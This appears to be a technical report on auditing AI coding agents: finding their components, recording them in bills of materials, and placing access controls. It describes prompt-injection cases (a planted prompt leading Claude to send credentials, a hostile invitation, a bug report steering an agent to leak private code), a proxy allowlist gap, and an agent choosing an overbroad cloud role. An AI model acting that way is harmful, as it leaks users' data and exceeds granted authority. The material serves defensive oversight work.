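Operating system records can reveal what happens inside a single tool call. In an example from *AgentSpy* (2026), the agent's log contains one successful call to a cache synchronisation script, but the operating system's records show that the script sent a file to an outside server. *Agent-Warden* (2026) warns that generated scripts, compiled programs and child processes may all be missing from application logs. On Linux, monitoring tools can observe them with eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the operating system's kernel. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF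 to record an agent's encrypted network communication and system calls from outside the agent.

Records at this level don't include the purpose of an action. *ExecWeave* (2026) explains that a process number doesn't show whether the process belongs to the main agent, a sub-agent, a tool or unrelated work running at the same time. The auditor therefore also needs the harness's log.

Canale and Soulis tested how well observation can identify agents on a Windows computer. They ran 12 artificial agents, three AI components and nine ordinary workloads, and repeated the set five times. Two simple rules based on behaviour also flagged every "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service without AI. Their own detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none of the twins. But for services that share a delivery network with others, it could recover the name only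 for one to five minutes after the connection. The test used a single workstation, so it shows what such evidence can reveal but does not provide reliable detection rates.

Observation also misses components that are inactive at the time. In the same test, about one scan in three detected an agent that worked intermittently. Ten independent scans would miss such an agent less than 2 per cent of the time, but scans may not be independent in practice. A job that always runs at five past the hour could escape every scan that runs on the hour, and a week of continuous monitoring could miss a monthly job.

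### Running harmless test actions

In a test action, the team causes a small effect and traces where it goes. For example, the team has the agent use its normal settings and credentials to add a text file containing a random string. The team then searches for the string in the repository, build logs, caches, finished packages and a test copy of the production service. It searches again after the next nightly job, because some effects are delayed, and then removes the file. The owners of every system the string might reach should agree to the test beforehand.

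Research also supports judging an agent by outcomes. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder, and measures which were possible in 13 configurations of three coding agents (Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI). OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the main agent's file-editing tool, but it allowed exactly the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary Build mode because the agent kept its shell. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell and allowed only 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in the default mode. The names of the settings would not have revealed this difference. A team could make a much shorter list based on its own sensitive resources.

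A successful test is strong evidence that a path exists, even if no document mentions it. A failed test is weaker evidence that no path exists, because the path may depend on a particular branch, file type or date, or a build step may have removed the marker. A harmless test action also can't show everything a harmful action could do with the same access.

### The methods applied to the twelve components

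In the twelve-component example, a coding agent can reach a production service and two other teams' builds through a CI job. What each method would reveal there depends on how far the auditor looks. Suppose the auditor:

- reads only the agent's configuration and its repository, which also defines the release job
- lists the credentials of the agent and both jobs
- works backwards from the production service and the package registry
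- observes the sandbox and the pipeline's machines during a week with a release
- has the agent test and push one marked file, which the jobs then process

| Component | Code and configuration | Credentials | Backward search | Observation | Test action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test runner | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Package mirror | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
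| CI job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Build cache | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Registry token | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Release job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deploy key | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Production service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Package registry | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Second team's build | – | – | – | – | – |
| Third team's build | – | – | – | – | – |
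| **Total** | **10** | **7** | **8** | **7** | **6** |

Reading code finds the most components, but the links between them are easy to miss. Both job definitions mention a cache, but a reader has to notice that it is the same one. Finding the marked file in the release job confirms that the two jobs share the cache. Observation misses the registry token and the registry because the CI job has permission to publish but normally doesn't.

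None of the five searches finds the other teams' builds, which download packages under their own identities on their own machines and are defined in other repositories. The auditor could find these builds by searching the whole organisation's package manifests for the package name, or by checking the registry's download records. The methods could have revealed these two components, but the auditor applied all five too narrowly.

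### Estimating how many components remain unseen

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's use in software inspection to 1992. In an inspection, two inspectors search the same document for faults, and the overlap between their findings is used to estimate how many faults both missed.

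The same calculation works for components. Suppose reading code reveals 30 components and observation reveals 24, with 18 in common.

| | Found by observation | Not found by observation |
|---|---|---|
| **Found by reading code** | 18 | 12 |
| **Not found by reading code** | 6 | Unknown |

Reading code revealed 18 of the 24 components that observation revealed, or 75 per cent. If it also revealed 75 per cent of all components, then the 30 it found are three quarters of the total, and the total is 40. In general, if two methods find *n*₁ and *n*₂ components with *m* in common, the estimate is:

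*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

The two methods together found 18 + 12 + 6 = 36 different components, so about four remain unseen.

When the overlap is small, one component more or less changes the result considerably. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, compared six models in a simulation and recommended a version by Chapman that corrects for small samples:

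*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

Chapman's formula gives 39.8 here, almost the same answer. But if two methods found six and five components, with only one in common, the basic formula would give 30 and Chapman's 20.

Both versions assume that the methods are independent, meaning that a component found by one method is no more likely than any other component to be found by the second. Methods that tend to miss the same components violate this assumption. In the twelve-component example, reading code revealed ten components, and the credential list revealed seven of those ten. The basic formula therefore gives a total of 10 × 7 / 7 = 10, even though both methods missed two builds. Both searches covered only one team's systems, so their overlap can't be used to estimate how many components exist elsewhere.

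The estimate can also be too low when some components are hard, but not impossible, for both methods to find. Suppose there are 50 components, 30 of them easy to find and 20 hard. Each method has an 80 per cent chance of finding an easy one and a 20 per cent chance of finding a hard one. On average, each finds 28, with 20 in common. Together they find 36, and the formula gives a total of about 39, so the team would expect three unseen components when there are 14.

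The estimate will instead be too high if the two searches specialise in different things. If one mainly finds credentials and the other mainly finds programs, they will have few findings in common even when both have worked well. The estimate will also be too high if the team fails to notice that two names refer to the same component. It is therefore most useful when both searches are broad and each could have found any component on the list.

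Two lists alone can't show whether the methods are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that use the method to count disease cases, recommends at least three sources for this reason. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested several models on documents with known faults. With fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger got more favourable results, but on the narrower question of whether a document needs another inspection. A low estimate is therefore a poor reason to stop searching, though a high one is a good reason to continue if the two methods overlap in scope.

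A team can also plant harmless components, such as an unused token with no rights, and count how many an auditor finds. Software testers have tried this with artificial faults. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones, and the same is probably true of planted components.

### Components that appear while the agent runs

Capture-recapture also assumes that the population stays the same between the two searches. This holds when inspectors read the same document, but an agent's components may change within an hour.

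Some tools are added while the agent runs. According to Hao and Tan, a harness that uses MCP requests a list of available tools from each server. The operator of a remote server can therefore add a tool without changing any file on the user's side. The configuration lists the agent's servers, but an auditor can identify the tools available in a particular session only from a record of what each server returned at the time.

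Agents can also start other agents. Chen and colleagues found that child agents in Codex and OpenCode had the same authority as their parent, while some specialised agents in Gemini CLI had much less. An auditor can represent all child agents with the same rights as one node in the reach graph, but each new kind of child agent needs its own assessment.

Components that an agent creates are harder to find because they may remain after the session ends. Suppose an employee asks an agent for a weekly sales report, and the agent writes a script and schedules it for every Monday. The script runs with the employee's permissions and may contain a copy of a database credential. It has no installer, so it won't appear in an inventory of installed software. Someone monitoring the computer could see it run only on a Monday.

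Canale and Soulis argue that agents leave behind many scripts, automations and MCP servers, and that some of these contain agents that create more. In their simple model, the number of components grows exponentially once they multiply faster than the organisation removes them. Canale and Soulis do not claim to have measured this, and nobody yet knows how often agents leave such components behind in ordinary offices.

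The most direct way to find these components is to compare the system before and after a session. The team records the files, scheduled tasks, running services, configuration and credentials, lets the agent work, and records them again. This is easiest in a fresh virtual machine, because on an employee's laptop the employee's changes are mixed in with the agent's. AgentSpy starts every run from the same disk image, so any differences from the image come from the run.

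A comparison of one machine doesn't cover components that the agent creates elsewhere, such as a new access token at a cloud provider or an automation in a repository. The team can look for these in each service's audit log, but only if the agent has its own account.

The comparison also cannot detect components that were already in place when the first record was made. If an earlier session had scheduled the Monday report, for example, the task would appear in both records. The team therefore has to examine the first record in full.

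## What should an inventory record, and how does it stay correct?

An auditor has to record an agent's components in a form that other people and programs can use. The software industry already has one, the bill of materials, a structured, machine-readable list of a system's components. Most bills of materials describe what a product consists of, but an inventory of an agent's components also has to cover what each one can do, which is harder to check and can change without any new software.

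### What existing bills of materials cover

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages and other parts of a piece of software. The main official guidance is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in July 2026 with 17 partner organisations, including the French, German and Italian cybersecurity agencies. It sets out 17 data fields. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, a cryptographic hash of its content, and the algorithm that produced the hash. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including who created it, when and with which tool.

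When somebody discovers a vulnerability in a library, a company can search its SBOMs to find which of its products contain that library. CISA's guidance creates no legal duties, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) describes technical requirements for SBOMs in its guideline TR-03183-2.

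CISA's fields apply to AI software too, but CISA added none specifically for AI and refers readers to the G7's work. That work began with a concept paper, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed it in May 2026 with a set of minimum elements, written in collaboration with the European Commission. They are voluntary and come on top of the general SBOM fields. There are 50 elements in seven clusters:

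| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, signature and date of the list |
| System | 9 | Components, data flows, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Version, hash, training methods, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware that the system runs on |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
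| Performance indicators | 2 | Robustness, uptime |

Some of these elements touch on what a system can do. The description of data flows may name the interfaces of external services, and the security controls may include access controls. But no element covers which operations an agent may perform or with which credentials. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered an element for a system's level of autonomy, which could help estimate the damage from a compromise, but decided against a separate one, noting that jurisdictions may address autonomy in different ways. In its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI expects the document to change as AI develops.

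Suppose two teams install the same version of a coding agent. One gives it a token that can read a test repository, and the other gives it a token that can publish packages to customers. Both installations have the same dependencies, model and hashes, so their SBOMs could be identical even though the second agent can do far more damage.

### How deep an inventory should go

A complete list of packages can become very long. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that together fill every role from collecting data to serving a model. They used a language model to suggest candidates and kept those whose use in production they could confirm from a primary source. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and following the chain of dependencies to its end leads to 11,508 packages. For every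 line of code in the 48 projects, indirect dependencies bring in nearly four more.

Even this count is too low. Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace the indirect dependencies of projects written in C and C++, and package managers don't list everything a program needs at run time, such as graphics drivers. But the stack is a composite, and a company that only calls a model over the internet would have a much shorter list.

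For vulnerability management, recording indirect dependencies is worth the effort. The 2021 US guidance asked only for top-level dependencies, but CISA now asks for all components, including indirect dependencies, so that a company can conclude from a package's absence that a newly reported vulnerability doesn't affect it. A list of only top-level dependencies can't support that conclusion, because the vulnerable package could be an indirect dependency.

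To assess an agent's reach, an inventory needs only one entry for a CI job, with a link to an SBOM that a tool generates at each build. The packages that the job installs share its identity and credentials, so thousands of separate entries for them would repeat the same details. The single entry and its linked SBOM hold the same information and are much easier to maintain.

A component needs its own entry if at least one of the following is true:

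- The agent uses it directly.
- It runs under an identity of its own.
- It is a credential.
- It stores something that another component later reads.

All twelve components in the earlier example qualify, including the build cache, which no package manager lists. A library that the CI job installs usually doesn't qualify.

The two records are most useful together. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in early 2026 attackers used a compromised dependency in the pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, to publish a release that stole cloud credentials. A company that used LiteLLM could have searched its SBOMs for the jobs that had installed this release, then checked the entries for those jobs to see which credentials to replace.

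### AgentRiskBOM

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a bill of materials for what an agent may do. It links to existing SBOMs for packages and models, and adds ten groups of fields:

| Field group | What it records |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version, importance to the business |
| Model | Provider, version, where it runs |
| Prompts and policy | Hashes of the prompts, rules for changing them |
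| Tools | Source, permissions, side effects, risk tier |
| Memory and data | Data sources, sensitivity, how long the agent keeps data |
| Orchestration | Framework, step limit, network access, sandbox |
| Autonomy and authority | Level of autonomy, approval steps, emergency stop |
| Other agents | Delegation, shared memory |
| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls and approvals |
| Provenance | Origin, date and signature of the record |

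Dutta and Moharir completed records for 13 open-source agents, including Cline, OpenHands and AutoGPT. Seven combined a high level of autonomy with powerful tools. Most would leave investigators little evidence after an incident. On a 100-point scale for audit evidence, coding agents averaged 34.6 and agents that mainly retrieve documents averaged 21.0.

Dutta and Moharir compared AgentRiskBOM with older formats on 16 dimensions, giving half a point for partial coverage. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, against 1.0 for SBOMs, 1.5 for AI bills of materials and 2.0 for machine-learning bills of materials. But the researchers chose the dimensions themselves. On the three that concern packages, models and datasets, AgentRiskBOM scored 1.0, no better than an ordinary SBOM. On the other thirteen, which concern agents, it got full marks and the older formats got none. The totals therefore depend heavily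 on how many dimensions of each kind were included. Two of the thirteen, a risk-rated comparison between versions and a score for forensic readiness, are also features of AgentRiskBOM's own software.

The scores do support the narrower claim that older formats have no dedicated fields for approval steps or the scope of a credential. The G7's elements would probably get some partial marks, since they can describe security controls and communication between agents.

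A test of how many risks each format makes visible has a similar weakness. Dutta and Moharir compiled 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as excessive agency and missing approval, and decided which fields a reviewer would need in order to notice each category. AgentRiskBOM revealed all the applicable categories, compared with 10.5 per cent for an SBOM and 20.9 per cent for a bill of materials for AI. Because AgentRiskBOM was designed around fields like these, its perfect score is weak evidence of how many risks a reviewer would notice in practice.

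They then made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off a log. Their software found all 33 and identified the type of each. This is useful to a team that wants to stop a release when an agent's permissions grow. However, every change was in a field that the software compares. If an administrator widens a token's permissions and nobody updates the record, the software finds nothing because the two versions of the record are identical.

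AgentRiskBOM records the authority that somebody has declared for an agent, but it does not test whether the declaration is true. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations. Its ten groups also centre on the agent and its tools, so they have no obvious place for a CI job that reacts to the agent's push.

### Records for skills and for single runs

Other proposals inventory units smaller than a whole agent. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a program that examines skills before installation. It generates a bill of materials in CycloneDX, one of the two widely used SBOM formats. It also writes a lockfile that fixes the exact versions to install and records each skill's trust score and analysis result.

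Unlike AgentRiskBOM, SkillFortify compares a skill's code with the capabilities the skill declares. Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes can't exceed its declaration, but the proof holds only within a formal model of how skills run. In a test on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms, but its reported F1 score of 96.15 per cent implies that it missed 20 of the malicious ones. A skill can also do harm within the capabilities it declares, and OpenClaw's marketplace doesn't require skills to declare any.

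An inventory of installed skills shows what was available to an agent, but not which skills it used. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes an inventory from the record of a particular run, which links each skill's identity and version with the permission decisions and the agent's actions. In Claude Code, for example, a skill can carry advance approval for certain Git commands. That approval lasts only for the turn in which someone invokes the skill, while the skill's instructions can stay in the model's input for longer, so an inventory can't show which permissions applied at a given moment.

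A bill of materials for skills helps a team decide whether to install version 3 of a skill. If that version later turns out to be malicious, run records show which sessions used it. They don't prove that the skill caused what happened next, because, as Xia and colleagues point out, an agent may load a skill's instructions without following them. Current products are weakest at keeping run records. When Xia and colleagues compared eight systems with their reference architecture, they rated 15 responsibilities as only partly met or not established, and 14 of those concerned evidence and feedback.

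None of these formats is an agreed standard yet, and more are appearing. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) provides a machine-readable schema for an agent bill of materials and a program that validates entries.

### A complete entry for a CI job

The CI job in the twelve-component example connects the agent to most of what it can reach. The entry below describes that job, with some invented details added. Its layout combines fields from the formats above with the checks needed to assess reach, and no standard prescribes it.

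| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Build-and-test job for the agent's repository | Workflow file |
| Identity | The CI platform's account for this job, separate from the agent's | Platform log |
| Owner | Lead engineer of the build team | Owner's confirmation |
| Version | Workflow file at commit `7c41e9a`, machine image with its hash, SBOM of the latest build | Hashes computed on the build machine |
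| Who can change it | Only the build team can edit the workflow file. The agent can change the tests and build scripts that the job runs | Repository rules and a test push |
| Trigger | Every push, including the agent's | Workflow file and a test push |
| Inputs | Repository, package mirror, build cache | File and network records |
| Credentials | Repository token: read-only, expires with the job. Registry token: can publish one package, no expiry date | The issuers' lists of permissions |
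| What it can change | The build cache, which the release job reads. The published package, which two other teams' builds install | A marked test file for the cache, download records for the package |
| Reach | Eight further components, including production | Reach graph |
| Check set for the agent | A developer reads the changed tests and approves each run on the agent's branch | Platform settings |
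| Effects without a check | Writing to the cache and publishing the package (two control gaps) | Interviews with the developers who approve runs |
| Last verified | 2 October 2026. Next check after any change, or by 2 November | Signed note by the auditor |

The evidence column records whether somebody tested a claim or only declared it. A workflow file is good evidence of what should start the job, but the test push shows what actually started it. If the only evidence for a credential's limits is the developer's description, a reviewer can see that and check the permissions with the issuer.

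An empty credentials field might mean that the job has no credentials or that nobody looked. CISA asks SBOM authors to state explicitly when information is unknown, and to distinguish this from information they are withholding. The same practice suits this entry, because "Credentials: unknown" gives readers a reason to investigate that they could easily miss if the field were blank.

The row on the agent's check records what the developer reads before approving, because a reader who saw only "human approval required" would probably assume the approval covered publishing.

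Software can fill in part of this entry by copying the trigger from the workflow file and generating the SBOM. For agents that developers write with a framework, AgentFlow can also extract the tools and approval rules. A person still has to determine the scope of the approval by asking the developers what they look at. The typical answers in the earlier table of component types can serve as a first draft, but not as evidence.

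### How an approved component changes

An approval applies to a component as it was when someone examined it. Later, its developer may publish a new version, or someone else may take over the project. A component can also gain authority without changing, like Hardy's compiler, which became dangerous when someone gave it a new permission. Dutta and Moharir call such changes "agentic authority drift" and note that the model, the code and the list of packages may appear unchanged.

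The usual defence against changed code is pinning, but a pin in a configuration file doesn't prove which code is running. In May 2026 the security company AIR found a flaw in how coding agents handled pinned plugins, and named it Plugin4Shell. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, it affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't verify that it had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the pin still looked intact.

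The flaw also affected users who had installed only reviewed and pinned plugins. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so different code could replace an installed plugin without any action by the user. The exposure depended partly on which service hosted the plugin's code. According to AIR, GitHub's naming rules block the form of the flaw that Claude Code, Codex and Copilot shared, but some other hosts allow it.

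AIR told the vendors in June. Anthropic released a fix in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI released one in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix when Help Net Security published its article. Google had deprecated Gemini CLI instead of fixing it, and advised users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity.

AIR's earlier research suggests that plugins and skills often change hands or purpose. AIR says a plugin it built as a demonstration reached more than 26,000 agents. It also says it found 925 skills in active use that others had taken over from their original maintainers, affecting 134,000 agents. These are AIR's own counts, and the company sells products it says protected customers against Plugin4Shell. The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence that the flaw was real than AIR's counts are of how widespread the danger was.

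An inventory that copied its version numbers from the configuration would have shown every plugin as approved. It would have been more useful to record the agent's version and a hash of the installed files. The agent was responsible for checking the pin, so its version shows who needs the fix. The hash, computed by a separate program, can be compared with the hash of the files the reviewer approved, and a mismatch reveals a replacement regardless of how it happened.

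A team can pin a service that runs on somebody else's computers only if the provider offers fixed versions. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent within three months, with no earlier version for customers to return to. Such a change can also weaken a check. For example, a filter tuned to the way one model words its refusals may work less well after the provider updates the model, although the team has changed nothing.

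Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile for the whole assembly, which would pin the model, prompts, filters and search indexes that a team tested together. They concede that a lockfile can't make a provider keep an old model available, so that would take a contract. Until then, a team can record the date of its last test and repeat the test regularly.

### Keeping the entries correct

Checking everything at fixed intervals is simple, but it leaves an inventory out of date much of the time. Suppose each of the twelve components changes once a year on average, at random and independently of the others. The team can then expect three changes per quarter, and the chance that nothing changes between quarterly reviews is *e*⁻³, or about 5 per cent. With monthly reviews, it is *e*⁻¹, or about 37 per cent.

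It is better to check an entry whenever something happens that could make it wrong. For a component in an agent's reach, the main events are:

- a new version of the component, or of the program that loads it
- a new owner or maintainer
- a new credential, or different permissions for an existing one
- a change to what triggers the component, what it reads or where it writes
- a change to the check, such as the removal of an approval step

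Many of these events leave a trace that software can detect. A program can compare the last verified entry with the current workflow file, the issuer's list of token permissions and the hashes of installed plugins. It can also compare the tools an MCP server offers at the start of a session with those it offered when it was approved. Unlike a comparison of two declarations, these checks can reveal a change that nobody reported. Scheduled reviews are still necessary for changes that leave no trace, such as when a developer stops reading the tests before approving a run.

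CISA's rules for SBOMs follow the same approach. Each new version of a product should have a new SBOM, and the author should issue a revised one after discovering an error. CISA acknowledges that this is hard for online services, which may change so often that a new SBOM each time would overwhelm the provider and the customer. It suggests that customers could retrieve snapshots through an API instead.

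When a comparison finds a difference, the team should mark the field as unverified until somebody has examined it. Overwriting the old value automatically would make the entry match the system again, but it would also make an unapproved change the new baseline. The team should also keep earlier versions of each entry, because investigators need to know after an incident what the CI job could publish at the time, which the current entry may no longer show.

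Before a team closes the entry for a component it has removed, it needs to check that the removal worked. Cline's team meant to delete a publishing token but deleted a different one by mistake, so the first token stayed valid. An inventory entry for that token could have stayed open until someone tried to use it and the registry refused.

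## Where should control over a component be placed once it is found?

The inventory entry for the CI job listed two unchecked effects, writing to the build cache and publishing a package. The team must decide where to add a check. The main options are the model and its harness, a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the service that holds the resource.

### Three places for a check

The best argument for placing control in the model and harness is that they have access to the user's request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. A classifier model, which reviews each tool call before the harness runs it, blocked the call because the role went far beyond the request. The cloud service couldn't have compared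 the role with the request, because it never receives the request.

A check based on the user's intentions fails when the user's own instructions are harmful. In an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into running a prompt that told Claude, among routine steps, to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that only limits on file and network access work in such a case.

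A gateway is a program that every tool call has to pass through. It can apply the same rules to many agents, whichever model or harness they use, and it can keep credentials away from the agents. In NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model*, an agent can act only if the network destination is on an allowlist, the service accepts the credential, and policy permits that type of action. A proxy holds the credentials and makes the call for the agent.

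A gateway can't block misuse that it doesn't check for. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs code in a virtual machine whose proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. The overlooked component was the API's file-upload function, which could be used to send files to someone else's Anthropic account. Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as permission to use every function at that address. A gateway also can't control the automation that a permitted push starts.

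A control at the service that holds the resource can check requests from every caller, including those that never pass through the agent's harness or gateway. In the twelve-component example, the CI job contacts the package registry, so only a check at the registry or inside the pipeline can refuse the publication. The weakness is that the service usually has only a credential by which to judge a request. Anthropic's servers couldn't tell Cowork's requests from those of any other client, so Anthropic put the new check in the virtual machine, where a proxy now accepts only that machine's own session token.

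If an effect happens later or under another identity, the check belongs at the resource. If the decision depends on what the user asked for, the harness has to make the decision or pass that information to whatever makes it.

### Who delegated the authority, and where the information came from

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and propose a layered design. An identity layer establishes who is acting, a delegation layer records what authority they received, an enforcement layer checks each call, and an audit layer keeps the evidence. The enforcement layer relies on two graphs:

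- The **delegation graph** records who gave authority to whom, from the user and the operator to the main agent and its sub-agents.
- The **provenance graph** records where information came from and where it can go. It covers instructions, documents, memory entries and tool outputs.

A check should allow an action only if the delegated authority covers it and the information that prompted it is allowed to trigger the use of that authority. Many tools appear in both the graph of delegated authority and the graph of information flow. For example, an agent needs permission to read an inbox, but the inbox also supplies text written by strangers.

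In Surapani and colleagues' example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The user delegated only the task of reading the calendar, so the delegation graph rules out opening the salary records or sending the email. The provenance graph shows that the instruction came from an invitation, so the system can refuse it even without recognising the text as an attack.

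Whether the system can make this decision depends on where the check runs:

| Place of the check | What it has | What it can do about the email |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and arguments | Block it, but not trace the address to the invitation without further records |
| Harness with both graphs | The task and the source of each argument | Refuse it for the right reason, unless the call bypasses the harness |
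| Wrapper around the email tool | The recipient | Refuse all outside recipients, including those the user wants |
| Gateway | A valid token and the recipient | The same, unless the token carries more information |
| Sandbox | The process and its network access | Block the connection, but not judge the purpose of an email |
| Email service | Usually just the credential | Refuse calls that bypass the harness, but not judge the task |

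No single place has both the full context and control over every route, so Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers. The example is invented, and they did not build or test the complete design.

At the registry, the delegation graph would show that the build team authorised the CI job, but not the agent, to publish. The provenance graph would show that part of the package comes from the agent. To refuse the package, the registry or the pipeline would need to check which change it came from and who approved that change.

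### Authority that shrinks, expires or lasts for one step

When one party delegates to another, the recipient should get no more authority than the giver has, and preferably less. Security engineers call this attenuation. If *S*₀ is the user's authority, *S*₁ the agent's and *S*₂ a sub-agent's, then each set should contain the next:

*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂

Suppose a developer can write to 20 repositories. The developer gives a coding agent write access to one branch of one repository, and the agent gives a sub-agent read-only access to the test files there. If hostile text misleads the sub-agent, the sub-agent still can't use its credential to change anything. Some tokens, such as macaroons, let a holder add restrictions like these before passing them on.

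Current products do little to narrow permissions when one agent calls another. Surapani and colleagues assessed an MCP server with standard authorisation, Amazon's Bedrock Agents and a hypothetical workflow across two organisations, and found that none of them narrowed permissions between steps. In Bedrock, for example, one agent calls another using its role's permissions, not a narrower set for the task.

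Even perfect attenuation of the agent's credential would leave the CI job's access to the registry unchanged, because the job's token doesn't derive from the agent's authority.

Expiry limits how long authority lasts, but most tokens expire after a fixed time, not when the task ends. A one-hour token used for a five-minute task remains usable for another 55 minutes. If the task takes longer than an hour, the token expires partway through, which encourages people to issue longer-lived tokens. A better system would also revoke authority when the task ends or the user cancels it, and would stop any pending calls.

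For the riskiest operations, a system can grant authority for one action at a time. The agent proposes an action, and an issuer provides a credential for it only after the action passes a check. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol includes a partial form of this, in which a client starts with narrow access and requests more when an operation needs it. For publishing, the credential could permit one upload of one file with a stated hash, so that outside code that got into the job could not use it to publish a different package.

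### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose a system that lends permissions to an agent and charges for them. The agent starts with a few baseline permissions and can borrow more within limits set by its owner. It cannot buy any combination that the organisation has forbidden, a limit called the ceiling. A separate issuer keeps the accounts and withdraws permissions when a lease expires or the budget runs out.

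The cost per minute is:

`cost = s × sum of (h × w) over all borrowed permissions`

- *w* is the power of a permission. Reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9.
- *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. In the main example, this is untrusted input, sensitive data and an external channel together. One of the three gives *s* = 1.5 and two give *s* = 3. The issuer refuses the third.
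- *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests, then falls again over time.

A session keeps these properties after the agent gives up a permission, because information the agent has read may still be in the model's input.

Suppose an agent that has read public bug reports is asked to repair a failing build in a public repository. The charge for reading the code is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Write access adds an external channel, so the charge for both permissions together is about 14 units per minute, including a small surcharge for the repeated request. The agent reads for six minutes, holds both permissions for another six and then returns them, for a total charge of 93 units. If it had borrowed both for 20 minutes from the start, the charge would have been 240 units.

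In a second example, hostile text in a bug report instructs the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories before its budget rules out a ninth, and it keeps access to each one for 11 to 18 minutes. The ceiling then blocks write access to a public repository, even after the agent has lost access to the private ones, so the agent cannot publish the code. The budget only limits how much private code the agent can read.

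Both examples come from a short simulation with illustrative parameters, so they show how the rules work but not how real agents would behave. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases. Nobody yet knows whether showing agents a price would change this.

The limits themselves don't depend on the agent's cooperation. With the example's budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 per minute, borrowed authority can add up to at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 power-minutes in an hour, unless the owner grants more. That is equivalent to 15 read permissions for the whole hour. However, this guarantee rests on four assumptions:

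1. Every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer.
2. The baseline contains no forbidden combination.
3. Every permission has correct labels for properties such as sensitive data.
4. Credentials expire on time, and the issuer can revoke them within a known delay.

The first assumption doesn't hold for the CI job, because its registry token is stored in the job's settings, outside the issuer's accounts. The team would have to bring the job's credentials under the same issuer.

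The design also blocks some legitimate work. An agent that has read both public bug reports and private code can't publish anything in that session, even if its task is to move private code to a public repository. Someone has to approve an exception or prepare a clean version for a separate session. Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one, because a disclosure can take seconds.

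### FAVA: checking a permission graph with a logic solver

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, use formal logic to decide whether an agent's next action is allowed. FAVA works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the task, rules and records of earlier actions. It extracts the data involved, the proposed actions, their destinations and any conditions.
2. An ordinary program turns this into a graph. Nodes carry labels such as "secret", and edges show how data moves and what must happen first.
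3. A solver looks for a set of permissions that lets the action run without breaking a rule. If none exists, it returns the path that causes the conflict.
4. A gateway allows or blocks the action.

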